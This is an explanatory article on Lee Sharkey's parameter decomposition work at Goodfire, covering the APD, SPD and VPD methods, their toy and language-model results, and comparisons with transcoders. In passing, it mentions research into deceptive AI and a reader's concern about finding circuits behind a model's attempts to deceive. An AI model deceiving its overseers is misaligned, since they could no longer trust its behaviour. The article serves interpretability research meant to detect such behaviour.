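# Lee Sharkey's work at Goodfire on scaling parameter decomposition

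## What is parameter decomposition, and why did Sharkey pursue it at Goodfire?

Parameter decomposition is a way of studying a trained neural network by writing its weights as a sum of simpler parts, each of which does a small part of the network's computation. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs. Lee Sharkey has developed the approach with Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and others, first at Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in advanced AI systems, and since 2025 at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

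### Weights, activations and rank-one parts

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training. They stay fixed once training ends, and most of them sit in matrices. The network turns each input into a list of numbers, multiplies that list by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear rule (often ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero) and passes the result to the next matrix. The intermediate lists, called activations, change with every input. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a plain-language account of the work, compares the weights to a program's source code and the activations to the values of its variables while it runs.

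Many neurons, meaning individual entries in a list of activations, respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. This works as long as few features are active at once, because the overlaps then cause little interference.

Matrices have an inner structure too. The simplest kind, a rank-one matrix, measures how far its input points along one direction and writes that amount along another. Here is a small matrix as the sum of two such parts:

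$$\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first part adds the two input numbers and writes the total along the direction (1, 2). The second part writes three times the difference between the two numbers into the first output. On the input (1, 1) the difference is zero, so deleting the second part would leave the output at (2, 4). On the input (1, −1) the total is zero, so deleting the first part would not change the output.

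Other splits also add up to the same matrix, so the sum alone doesn't determine which split is better. Cutting the matrix into its two columns, for example, also gives two rank-one parts, but both inputs use both parts. If (1, 1) and (1, −1) are typical of the network's inputs, the first split is better because the network uses only one part at a time. Parameter decomposition searches for splits like the first across all of a network's matrices at once.

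### From Apollo to Goodfire

Sharkey worked on activations before turning to weights. According to MATS, a research training programme in which Sharkey mentors, Sharkey worked on sparse autoencoders at the AI company Conjecture as a way to address superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to describe activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Sharkey, Braun and Beren Millidge published an early report on this approach in December 2022, and SAEs later became the field's most popular tool. Sharkey then co-founded Apollo, which launched in May 2023, and led interpretability work there.

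Sharkey moved to Goodfire in the first half of 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), published in January, still listed Apollo as the affiliation for Sharkey and Bushnaq. When Daniel Filan released his podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* in early June, he introduced Sharkey as a Goodfire researcher who had recently left Apollo.

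Sharkey explained the move from Apollo to Goodfire in *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, a conversation with Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution. Apollo had decided to concentrate on evaluations, which test what AI systems do, leaving the interpretability team "a bit in the lurch". Sharkey agreed with the decision and remained somewhat involved with Apollo. Goodfire was a natural place to go because Sharkey admired the team and had introduced two of its founders to each other. Labenz suggested that Goodfire's $50 million of funding, and the computing power it could buy, must also have helped, and Sharkey agreed.

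Braun and Bushnaq also moved from Apollo to Goodfire, bringing an existing research programme with them. The first parameter decomposition paper appeared under Apollo's name. The second, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), appeared under Goodfire's, but according to a footnote, Bushnaq and Braun did their share of the work mainly while at Apollo.

### The case against activation dictionaries

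Sharkey helped to introduce sparse autoencoders, but he wants to replace them. His main worry is that the dictionary of activations they learn can fill up with distinctions that the network never uses. For example, in a network that recognises cats, pictures of cats in different positions produce somewhat different activations, and a large dictionary may have an entry for each position. But the network may treat them all simply as cats. The entries would then describe the pictures accurately without explaining how the network works. A Goodfire researcher made the same complaint about dictionary methods generally, saying that they reveal "a lot about the structure of the dataset" and rather less about the computation.

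In practice, this shows up as feature splitting. A larger dictionary for the same activations yields narrower features, and there is no obvious size at which to stop. Features can also split in odd ways. In an example Sharkey gave on The Cognitive Revolution, a small dictionary has one entry for words beginning with "e", while a larger one has an entry for "elephant" and another for all the remaining "e" words.

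The clearest case is a layer that passes its input on unchanged. A transcoder, a sparse replacement that learns to imitate a layer's output, might need a million entries to carry a million features across, even though the layer performs one very simple operation.

A dictionary also doesn't explain how features are arranged, because it treats its entries as separate units. Sharkey and Filan discussed how the features for Einstein, Munich and lederhosen point in similar directions, and how the days of the week lie in order around a circle. Sharkey's hypothesis is that the network groups things together because it will later apply the same operation to them. On this view, it applies some "German" operation to all the German items, and one rotation can take any day to the next. Sharkey conceded that this might leave a similar puzzle, since the operations could have an unexplained geometry of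 their own.

In June 2025 Sharkey collected these complaints in an essay, *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, and added that nobody had a satisfactory definition of "feature". He proposed starting with mechanisms, the parts of a good decomposition of the weights, and defining a feature as whatever property of the input activates a mechanism. Splitting should then eventually stop, because the mechanisms must add up to a fixed set of weights, which leaves much less room for new parts than a dictionary that can grow indefinitely.

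This diagnosis is strong, and the example of the unchanged input is hard to rebut. But the case for switching to weights still depended on results that had yet to come, and Sharkey stressed that the approach resolved the problems "in theory". Readers pushed back in the comments. Adam Shai thought that decomposing parameters sounded much like decomposing activations, with the nouns changed. Sharkey replied that most of the older ideas do carry over, and denied having called the approach a new paradigm.

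Sharkey had argued that no mechanism can go missing if the parts sum to the whole. Another reader objected that one might explain many small parts and be left with a big one that nobody can explain. That seems right, since including a part in the sum doesn't make it understandable. Dictionary methods have also improved, and Goodfire credits newer versions with promising results on feature splitting.

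### The first method: APD

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, turned the idea into a procedure, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). They string all of a network's weights together into one long vector and look for a set of vectors, the components, that meet three conditions:

- **Faithful:** the components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimal:** on any given input, as few components as possible suffice to reproduce the network's output.
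- **Simple:** each component involves little machinery, which they define as low rank in few matrices.

The conditions are needed together. Without simplicity, the undivided network would be a perfect answer, since it is a single component that sums to itself. Faithfulness is needed because the components could otherwise produce the same outputs as the network through different computations.

Training starts from random components. For each input, APD estimates how much each component mattered using gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a weight changes slightly. It then runs the network with only the *k* highest-scoring components and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original network's. Two other terms in the training objective encourage the components to sum to the original weights and to have low rank.

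Braun and colleagues tried this on toy networks small enough for them to say in advance what the right answer should be. One came from earlier work on superposition. It squeezes five inputs through two dimensions and then reconstructs them:

$$\hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

Here *W* has five columns, one per input, and a column matters only when its input is present, so the correct decomposition has five rank-one parts. Standard matrix factorisations could find at most two, because *W* has only two rows. APD found all five, and it also succeeded on a version with 40 inputs and 10 dimensions. In the two cases, the directions matched the true columns with cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, where 1 is an exact match, but the lengths were only about 89% and 94% of the correct values.

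A harder network computes 100 functions, each of the form *x* + ReLU(*x*), with only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. APD learned a component for each function. Braun and colleagues tested these components by deleting half of them at a time. The output barely changed when they kept the components relevant to the input, but the error rose sharply when they deleted relevant ones. However, some components contained traces of a second function, and this was more common when they spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

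APD was only applied to toy models, partly because of how much computation it required. Each component is as large as the whole network. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz calculated that splitting a billion-parameter model into a million components would produce a quadrillion numbers. Braun and colleagues estimated that, in the worst case, the computation would scale roughly with the square of the parameter count, though they expected more efficient versions to be possible.

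The other reason was that someone has to choose *k*, the number of components active on an input, in advance, and small errors in that setting spoil the result. Sharkey told Filan that with toy networks, the team could search for the values of *k* that gave the known answer. Nobody knows the right answer for a language model. The toy results therefore show only that APD can reach the right decomposition when the person tuning it already knows what that is.

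The algorithm, which Sharkey called "janky", also used gradients to estimate how important each component was, and these estimates could be misleading. If a network already gives nearly all its attention to one word, a small change to the component responsible has almost no effect, so the component looks unimportant even though deleting it would have a large effect.

### The second method: SPD

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues released in June 2025, keeps the aims and replaces most of the machinery. It starts from the smallest possible pieces. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of rank-one subcomponents, each with a direction *V* that it reads from and a direction *U* that it writes to:

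$$W\approx\sum_{c}U_cV_c^{\top}$$

For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, one subcomponent takes 2,000 numbers, while an APD component would take a million for that matrix alone. The number of subcomponents can exceed the matrix's rank, which allows for superposition. The drawback is an extra step at the end, because a mechanism that spans several ranks or layers is split into subcomponents that someone has to group.

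SPD also drops both *k* and the gradient scores. A tiny network attached to each subcomponent looks at how strongly the current activations point along the reading direction, and predicts a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask:

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,\qquad r\ \text{drawn uniformly from}\ [0,1]$$

When *g* is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength. When *g* is 0, its strength can be anything from zero to full, and when *g* is 0.95, it can lose up to 5%. The output has to stay the same whatever strength is drawn, while a penalty pushes every *g* towards zero. Lowering *g* therefore reduces the penalty, but it can change the output if the subcomponent is needed.

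The random masks also guard against a problem Labenz had raised with APD. He asked what stops its active components from drifting into a different algorithm while other components, which never run, absorb the difference and keep the sum correct. Sharkey called this a fairly reasonable concern. SPD turns on the supposedly idle subcomponents at random strengths during training, so anything hidden in them would spoil the output. The protection is statistical, since Bushnaq and colleagues drew only one set of masks per training step.

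They ran SPD on all of APD's main toy networks and on some that had defeated it.

| Toy network | Size | What SPD recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | 5 inputs in 2 dimensions; 40 in 10 | One subcomponent per input, with cosine similarity 1.000 and lengths within about 1% |
| Superposition with an identity matrix in the middle | Same sizes | The same, with lengths within about 3%, plus 2 or 10 subcomponents for the identity matrix |
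| Shared neurons, one layer | 100 functions on 50 neurons | 100 subcomponents on the input side, one per function; 50 on the output side that act together |
| Shared neurons, two layers | 100 functions on 25 + 25 neurons | The same pattern, spread over both layers |
| Shared neurons, three layers | 102 functions on 17 + 17 + 17 neurons | 102 on the input side and 51 on the output side, over all three layers |

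The identity matrix is the important addition because it passes its input through unchanged, and a transcoder would keep splitting features forever in that case. Sharkey had told Filan that he wanted to see this experiment done. APD failed on it. SPD had more subcomponents than it needed, but it used only two for the two-dimensional identity matrix, and the others shrank to almost nothing. Two and ten dimensions are both very small, but this was the first direct evidence for the claim that faithfulness stops feature splitting.

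The network with 50 shared neurons is a less clear test. APD had divided its output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per function. SPD instead gave 50 subcomponents that were nearly all active on every input, and Bushnaq and colleagues interpreted them as a single mechanism of rank 50. They concluded that APD had been wrong, probably because *k* was badly chosen. They also said they had not known beforehand which answer to expect, so part of the "ground truth" here came from the method under test. SPD can make the same mistake. When the importance penalty was too high, it also split the output matrix into about 100 pieces. That failure was detectable, because the reconstruction error rose and the importance values fell well below 1.

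Labenz asked how anyone could know that 50 active pieces are really one. Sharkey answered that it depends on how finely one chooses to divide the network. He said that no decomposition is simply the right one, because they all cut a continuous object into discrete parts.

In these toy models, Bushnaq and colleagues could do the grouping by inspection because they knew roughly what to look for. Grouping in a network without a known answer would need an algorithm, which they did not yet have. Results on the two- and three-layer networks also varied with the random starting point. In May 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, superseded the toy results by applying a successor method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), to a language model.

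## How does the 2026 method take a language model's weights apart?

VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and predicted importance values. Its two main additions are a search for the most damaging way to remove the subcomponents predicted to be unimportant, and a penalty that discourages one subcomponent from serving several unrelated functions. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* illustrates the aim with a fact a language model might store, that Paris is the capital of France. On a prompt unrelated to France, the output should be the same whether the weights that hold this fact are deleted or kept.

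Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a small transformer, the standard design for language models. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Each of its four layers has six weight matrices, four in attention, which moves information between positions, and two in an MLP, which processes each position separately. VPD splits all 24 matrices at the same time but leaves out the embedding, which turns tokens into activations and back.

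### Subcomponents and a remainder

VPD writes each matrix as a sum of subcomponents plus a remainder, the Delta-component:

$$W^l=\sum_c U^l_c(V^l_c)^{\top}+\Delta^l$$

Here *l* labels the matrix and *c* the subcomponent. In SPD, the subcomponents only approximately summed to the original weights, but in VPD the sum is exact because it includes Δ, which is defined as the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.

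Since Δ can have any rank, it could in principle contain the whole network, and the equation would then hold but be useless. VPD prevents this by fixing the importance of Δ at zero, so that the output has to be preserved when Δ is removed, and by penalising the squared size of its entries. Training also begins with 400 steps that only fit the subcomponents to the weights.

Attention uses "query" and "key" matrices to determine which earlier positions to draw on. These matrices have 768 rows and columns, but Bushnaq and colleagues gave them only 512 subcomponents each. Unless the matrices happen to have low rank, some of their content must stay in the remainder, Δ. The MLP matrices, by contrast, have several times as many subcomponents as their rank.

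### Predicting which parts matter

SPD attached a tiny network to each subcomponent, which took only one number as input. VPD uses one large transformer for all the subcomponents. The transformer takes as input the activations entering all 24 matrices at every position in the text, and outputs a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each position. Unlike the language model, it can also use activations from later positions, which makes sense because a calculation early in a sentence may matter only when a calculation at a later word uses its result.

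The dimensions in the paper imply that this importance network has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. A network that large might pick out combinations of parts that produce the right output through a different computation from the model's, so the rest of the training has to rule these out.

The importance minimality penalty pushes the predictions towards zero:

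$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{b,t,l,c}\left|g^l_{b,t,c}\right|^p$$

*B* is the number of texts in a batch and *T* is the number of positions in each text. The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At first, an importance of 0.1 receives a penalty of only 0.01, which makes the problem easier to optimise. By the end it receives about 0.40, while an importance of 1 still receives 1, so the total penalty comes closer to counting how many parts are active at all.

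Bushnaq and colleagues later found that SPD had allowed slightly negative importance values. In a smaller repair, they prevented these values, which removed most of the false splitting that SPD had produced when its importance penalty was too high.

### Comparing the outputs

As in SPD, a mask *m* between *g* and 1 scales each subcomponent. The masked parts, together with a masked Δ, form new weight matrices *W′*. VPD runs the language model with these and measures how far its predictions have moved:

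$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_b D\Big(f(x_b\mid W),\;f(x_b\mid W'(m))\Big)$$

*D* is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the original model gives two tokens 50% each and the masked model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51. *D* compares only the final predictions, so a part can change the activations in the middle of the network and still be unimportant if later layers cancel the change or are unaffected by it.

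The full objective has five terms. Two of them use the formula above, with different ways of choosing the masks.

| Term | What it penalises | Property it enforces | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changed predictions under deliberately damaging masks | Mechanistic faithfulness | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changed predictions under random masks | Mechanistic faithfulness | 0.5 |
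| Importance minimality | High importance values | Minimality: few parts per input | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Parts that are important at many positions | Simplicity | 0.0001 |
| Delta-L2 | A large remainder | Parameter faithfulness: the parts sum to the weights | 10,000,000 |

The last weight is so large because the entries of Δ are so small. By the end of training their mean square was 0.0000024.

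### Why the parts must be removable in any combination

VPD requires the model's output to stay the same no matter which of the unimportant parts are deleted, fully or partly. This is a much stricter test than a simpler method would use, which is to delete all of them at once and check that the output stays the same.

Suppose two subcomponents, A and B, affect the score for the token "her". A adds 3, B subtracts 3, and the rest of the network contributes 5.

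| A | B | Score for "her" |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 5 |
| off | off | 5 |
| off | on | 2 |
| on | off | 8 |

Deleting both A and B changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant under the simpler test. But each has a large effect that the other cancels. With masks, the score is 5 + 3(*m*<sub>A</sub> − *m*<sub>B</sub>). If *g* were 0 for both parts, the score could be anywhere from 2 to 8, so VPD has to mark both as important. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, some other methods for finding subnetworks look for the largest set of parts they can delete without changing the output. Such a search could delete A and B together without revealing that either had an effect.

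The paper also argues from a counterexample, a decomposition that passes the simpler test perfectly but explains nothing. Each training input *x* gets its own component θ<sub>x</sub>, which gives the same output as the original network on *x*. That component has an importance of 1 on *x* and 0 on all other inputs. A final component, equal to the original weights minus all the others, has an importance of 0 everywhere. The components sum exactly to the original weights, only one is active on each training input, and the output is always right. But this is only a lookup table. One could build it without looking inside the network, and it would be no help with a new input.

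VPD's requirement rules out inventing a separate component for each input. On input *x*₁, the component invented for *x*₂ is supposed to be unimportant, so turning it on should not change the output. But nobody designed the two components to work together, so their sum will generally give a different output. The network's real mechanisms pass this test more easily because the original network already runs with all of its parts switched on.

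The same requirement is what should allow explanations of single inputs to add up. Say that the network needs the set of parts *S*₁ on one input and *S*₂ on another. On the first input, anything in *S*₂ that isn't also in *S*₁ is unimportant, so including it should make no difference. The same holds the other way round, and the combined set works on both:

$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)\approx f(x_1\mid\theta),\qquad f\Big(x_2\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)\approx f(x_2\mid\theta)$$

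One could extend the explanation from single prompts to all prompts that involve closing a bracket, then to wider kinds of text, and eventually to the whole network. Without the requirement, adding the parts for a second prompt might ruin the explanation of the first.

The logic holds if the parts can be removed in any combination. In practice this is only approximately true, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how good the approximation has to be for explanations to combine reliably.

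*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) provides a little outside evidence on whether the requirement improves the parts. The researchers trained a modified VPD with and without the two masked reconstruction terms, on one matrix from each of three language models. An AI judge then tried to pick the odd one out of five texts, four of which activated one subcomponent and one of which activated another. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On GPT-2 small, the smallest of the models, the judge was right 43% of the time with the masked terms and 28% without them. On the two larger models the scores stayed between 24% and 30% either way, so both versions had largely failed and the comparison shows little. Cao and colleagues think the requirement is valuable in principle but doubt that parts satisfying it can be found in practice.

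### From random masks to damaging ones

There are too many combinations of masks to test them all, so SPD drew one set at random per training step, expecting that any harmful combination would eventually turn up. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they had underestimated how badly this can fail in a language model. After training with random masks alone, they could still find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

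For example, if both parts of the cancelling pair wrongly have an importance of 0, random masks move the score by 1 on average, while the worst choice moves it by 3. With 100 such pairs, random masks would typically move the score by about 12, because most of the changes offset each other, while the worst choice would move it by 300.

VPD therefore searches for bad masks using gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers in whatever direction most increases some quantity. Here the numbers are the mask settings and the quantity is the KL divergence. A training step goes roughly as follows:

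1. Run the original model on 64 texts and record its predictions.
2. Use the importance network to predict *g* for every subcomponent at every position.
3. Adjust the damaging masks to increase the divergence, keeping each one between *g* and 1.
4. Run the model with the damaging masks, and separately with random ones.
5. Update the subcomponents and the importance network to reduce the five penalties.

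This repeats 400,000 times. The damaging masks get only three small adjustments per step, but they carry over from one step to the next, so the search doesn't restart with each batch. Bushnaq devised the adversarial loss with some input from Linda Linsefors, an independent researcher. Oliver Clive-Griffin of Goodfire came up with the idea of carrying the masks over.

With this shortcut, training could leave the stored masks stuck where they no longer do much damage, so the adversarial loss would fall without the decomposition getting better. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues start the search afresh on each batch and run it for more steps. They also keep random masks in training, mainly because learning can otherwise stall early, but also to stop the method from favoring rare worst cases over typical ones.

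A search with no limits would be too strict. Under superposition, many idle circuits each add a little interference, which is harmless because it mostly cancels out. For example, if 500 idle circuits each add 0.01 to a score and another 500 each subtract 0.01, their total effect is zero. But a search that deletes only the circuits that subtract would raise the score by 5, and VPD would then have to classify all 1,000 as important.

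The evaluation uses the same mask settings for every text in a batch, because a setting that exploits accidental noise in one text is unlikely to do much harm in the others, whereas a real defect in the decomposition should show up in many of them. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of someone who deletes a model's knowledge of biology and needs it to behave normally on other subjects, but could tolerate an odd result on a rare input that the deletion happened to disrupt. They suggest asking for enough robustness to cover the deletions people might realistically make, and concede that this isn't a fully satisfying answer. I think that's the right kind of standard, but it makes "faithful" depend on what someone plans to do with the decomposition.

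### Separating unrelated jobs

Even a rank-one part can do two jobs. Sharkey noticed subcomponents that seemed to do one thing when the activations pointed along the reading direction and something unrelated when they pointed the opposite way. Two parts that write to the same direction can also merge without any increase in rank:

$$UV_A^{\top}+UV_B^{\top}=U(V_A+V_B)^{\top}$$

Bushnaq and colleagues cite a toy construction in which 64 rank-one circuits run through layers only 21 neurons wide. The circuits form groups of eight that share neurons, and each group sums to a single rank-one matrix. Only one circuit is active at a time, so the importance penalty would be just as low for the eight merged matrices as for the 64 separate circuits.

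To break up such mergers, Bushnaq designed a penalty on how often each part is important:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{l,c}s^l_c\log_2\!\left(1+s^l_c\right),\qquad s^l_c=\sum_{b,t}\left|g^l_{b,t,c}\right|^p$$

When every importance is either 0 or 1, *s* is simply the number of positions in the batch where the part is important. Take a merged part that is active at 14 positions, seven for each job. Leaving aside the division by *BT*, which is the same in every case, the costs are:

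| Arrangement | Importance penalty | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One merged part, active at 14 positions | 14 | 14 × log₂(15) ≈ 54.7 |
| Two parts, active at 7 positions each | 7 + 7 = 14 | 2 × 7 × log₂(8) = 42 |
| Two parts, both active at all 14 positions | 14 + 14 = 28 | 2 × 14 × log₂(15) ≈ 109.4 |

The importance penalty is the same whether the two jobs are merged or separate, but the frequency penalty is lower when they are separate. If the network needs both halves at all 14 positions, splitting the part doubles both penalties, so the part stays whole.

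The masks discourage feature splitting, which parameter decomposition is supposed to avoid, even though this arithmetic might seem to reward cutting a single job into two specialised halves. Each half would have to do the whole job alone at its own seven positions, and the output there would have to stay the same whether the other half was on or off. That is possible only if each half barely responds to the other's inputs, in which case they are arguably separate jobs.

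Description length provides a justification for the logarithm. Storing a part's numbers with limited precision introduces a small error every time the network uses the part. Keeping the total error below a fixed limit therefore takes more bits per number for parts the network uses more often, and the number of bits grows with the logarithm of use. Multiplying by the number of uses gives a formula of this shape. However, Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula largely by trial and error.

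### Simplicity and clustering remain open

Rank and frequency both describe the weights that the network uses on an input, but the goal is to understand the computation, including what happens when several parts feed into the same nonlinear neuron. Even a few weights could interact in a complicated way. Bushnaq and colleagues call their measures proxies and say that nobody has a principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. The frequency penalty fixes one known failure of rank, but there may be others.

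The method also depends on parts being idle some of the time. In the comments on Bushnaq and colleagues' forum post, a reader worried that the circuits most worth finding, such as those behind a model's attempts to deceive, might be active on a large share of tokens. An author replied that VPD can find parts that are active almost everywhere, and had found some, but would struggle to separate many such circuits in the same layer. If two circuits were always active together, the training objective would not favour separating them.

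Finally, VPD groups subcomponents into components only after training. The clustering method, which Bushnaq first devised and Michael Ivanitskiy developed further, looks for the grouping with the shortest description:

$$\text{description length}=\log_2 k\,\sum_i s_i\;+\;\alpha\sum_i r_i s_i$$

There are *k* groups. Group *i* contains *r*<sub>i</sub> subcomponents and is active at *s*<sub>i</sub> positions, meaning that at least one of its subcomponents is important there. The first term measures the length of a description of which groups are active, and the second measures the length of a description of their contents. The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs of groups, choosing at random among the few best merges to avoid getting stuck.

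Merging reduces the first term, but all members of a merged group are counted even when only one is active. The setting α controls how much that matters. With 10,000 groups and two subcomponents that are active equally often, an α of about 60 allows a merger only if each is active at least 90% of the time that the other is. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully because they found most subcomponents understandable on their own and rarely used the groups.

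Grouping parts by when they are active seems sound. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ten measures of similarity on 20 decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms. When the number of groups was set correctly, grouping by joint activity scored 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match to the known mechanisms and 0 is chance. The best measure not based on joint activity scored 0.25. This supports the algorithm's use of joint activity, but it doesn't settle how many groups a language model should have.

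The current version also compares activity only at the same position. In some mechanisms, a query part acts on one word and a key part acts on an earlier one, and the algorithm can't detect that the two belong together.

Clustering after training also makes the masking test stricter than it needs to be. If the cancelling parts A and B belonged to one component, a single mask would scale them together, their effects would always cancel, and the component would rightly count as unimportant. VPD masks them separately because it hasn't grouped them yet. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how often this happens in practice, and they suggest that later methods could cluster during training.

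## What did the 67-million-parameter experiment show, and how far can it be trusted?

VPD described the model with far fewer active parts per token than its matrices allow, and many of the parts have recognisable functions. But an intensive search can still find ways to wreck the model by deleting only parts that VPD had marked as unimportant.

Braun trained the model on part of The Pile, a large public collection of text and code. VPD decomposed only the model's non-embedding parameters, about 28 million of the 67 million. It started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. At a typical position in a text, 205 had an importance above zero. For comparison, the 24 matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432.

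### How much of the model the parts reproduce

Bushnaq and colleagues first measured how well the model predicts text when it keeps only some of its parts. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Every row after the first leaves out the remainder Δ.

| What the model runs with | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
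| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Every part scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column compares each loss with the original model's training history. A value of 11.8% means the reduced model predicts text about as well as the original did after 11.8% of its training.

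The two columns give very different impressions. A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 undoes most of the training, even though it lowers the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token only from 6.7% to 5.3%. This is because loss falls very slowly towards the end of training. This model trained on about 52 billion tokens, nearly 800 per parameter, so the slow stretch was probably long. Bushnaq and colleagues found only one published figure to compare with, 10% for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries in a single layer of GPT-4. They warn that the comparison assumes the two models used their training equally efficiently.

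If the unimportant parts had no effect, every row after the second would have a loss of 2.72, so the gap between 2.72 and 2.94 roughly measures their combined effect. Training directly on the "only important parts" condition would almost close the gap, but Bushnaq and colleagues chose not to because that test is too easy to cheat.

### What happens under attack

The harder test is to search for the most damaging strengths for the unimportant parts. More search steps find worse damage, measured as the KL divergence from the original predictions:

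| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Bushnaq and colleagues note for scale that setting all the weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67.2. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln(50,277), or about 10.8. So after 160 steps, the damaged model does much worse than uniform guessing because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens.

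Bushnaq and colleagues don't think the ideal score is zero, because of the interference from idle circuits described earlier. They concede that those circuits slightly affect the output, so a description without them is only "mostly" faithful. They also don't know whether this decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single inputs to be combined.

The interference argument is sound, but interference probably doesn't explain most of the damage here. The search had to use the same settings for all 128 texts in the batch, so a divergence of 40 suggests real defects more than accidental noise. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much greater robustness is achievable. They suggest, among other things, aiming the search at combinations of parts that matter in practice, such as those that other texts in the batch need.

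### Comparison with transcoders

Bart Bussmann, a co-author at MATS, trained two kinds of transcoder on the same model. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP, while a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers. The test replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose.

VPD clearly outperformed transcoders trained in the usual way, to imitate the activations at each layer. It raised the loss less for a given number of active parts, under all three of Bussmann's ways of counting them. But VPD was trained on the model's final predictions, which the test measures, and these transcoders were not. When Bussmann trained transcoders on the final predictions too, the best of them beat VPD.

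Those transcoders had a different weakness. Some had trained on clean inputs, meaning the activations of the original model. Others had trained on inputs that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Each kind did well in its own condition and badly in the other:

| Method | Rise in loss, clean inputs | Rise in loss, inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
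| Per-layer transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Bushnaq and colleagues infer that the second kind of transcoder had learned to correct one another's mistakes instead of copying what each MLP does, which is a good reason to distrust them as explanations. The comparison still gives VPD some advantage, because its training masks random subsets of the matrices and so covers conditions similar to both tests. Training transcoders on a mixture of the two conditions would make the comparison fairer.

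*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) provides related evidence from a toy network with a known algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders could match the network's behaviour but explain it incorrectly, replacing a computation that took several successive steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

### Are the parts meaningful and stable?

Clive-Griffin used the odd-one-out test, in which an AI judge looks for the text that doesn't belong, to check whether the parts are understandable. VPD's parts scored about as well as the layer-by-layer transcoders and better than the transcoders trained on final predictions. This result depends on counting importances below 0.1 as inactive. Without that cut-off, the scores were much lower. The cut-off seems reasonable, since dropping those weak activations raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

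Feature splitting was the main complaint against dictionaries of activations, so the next test matters more for the case for weights. Bussmann ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents. The number that VPD used stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 throughout, and the quality of the reconstruction hardly changed. With transcoders, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. (This test counts a part as in use if it activates at least once per million tokens, so the totals aren't comparable with the 9,972 above.)

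SPD's false splitting doesn't contradict this result, because it appeared when the importance penalty was too high, not when more subcomponents were available.

VPD could find a stable number of parts but different parts each time. To check, Sharkey compared runs that differed only in their random starting point, matching each part with the most similar part in another run. An average similarity of 1 would mean that the runs agreed perfectly.

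| What is compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Untrained VPD subcomponents | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |

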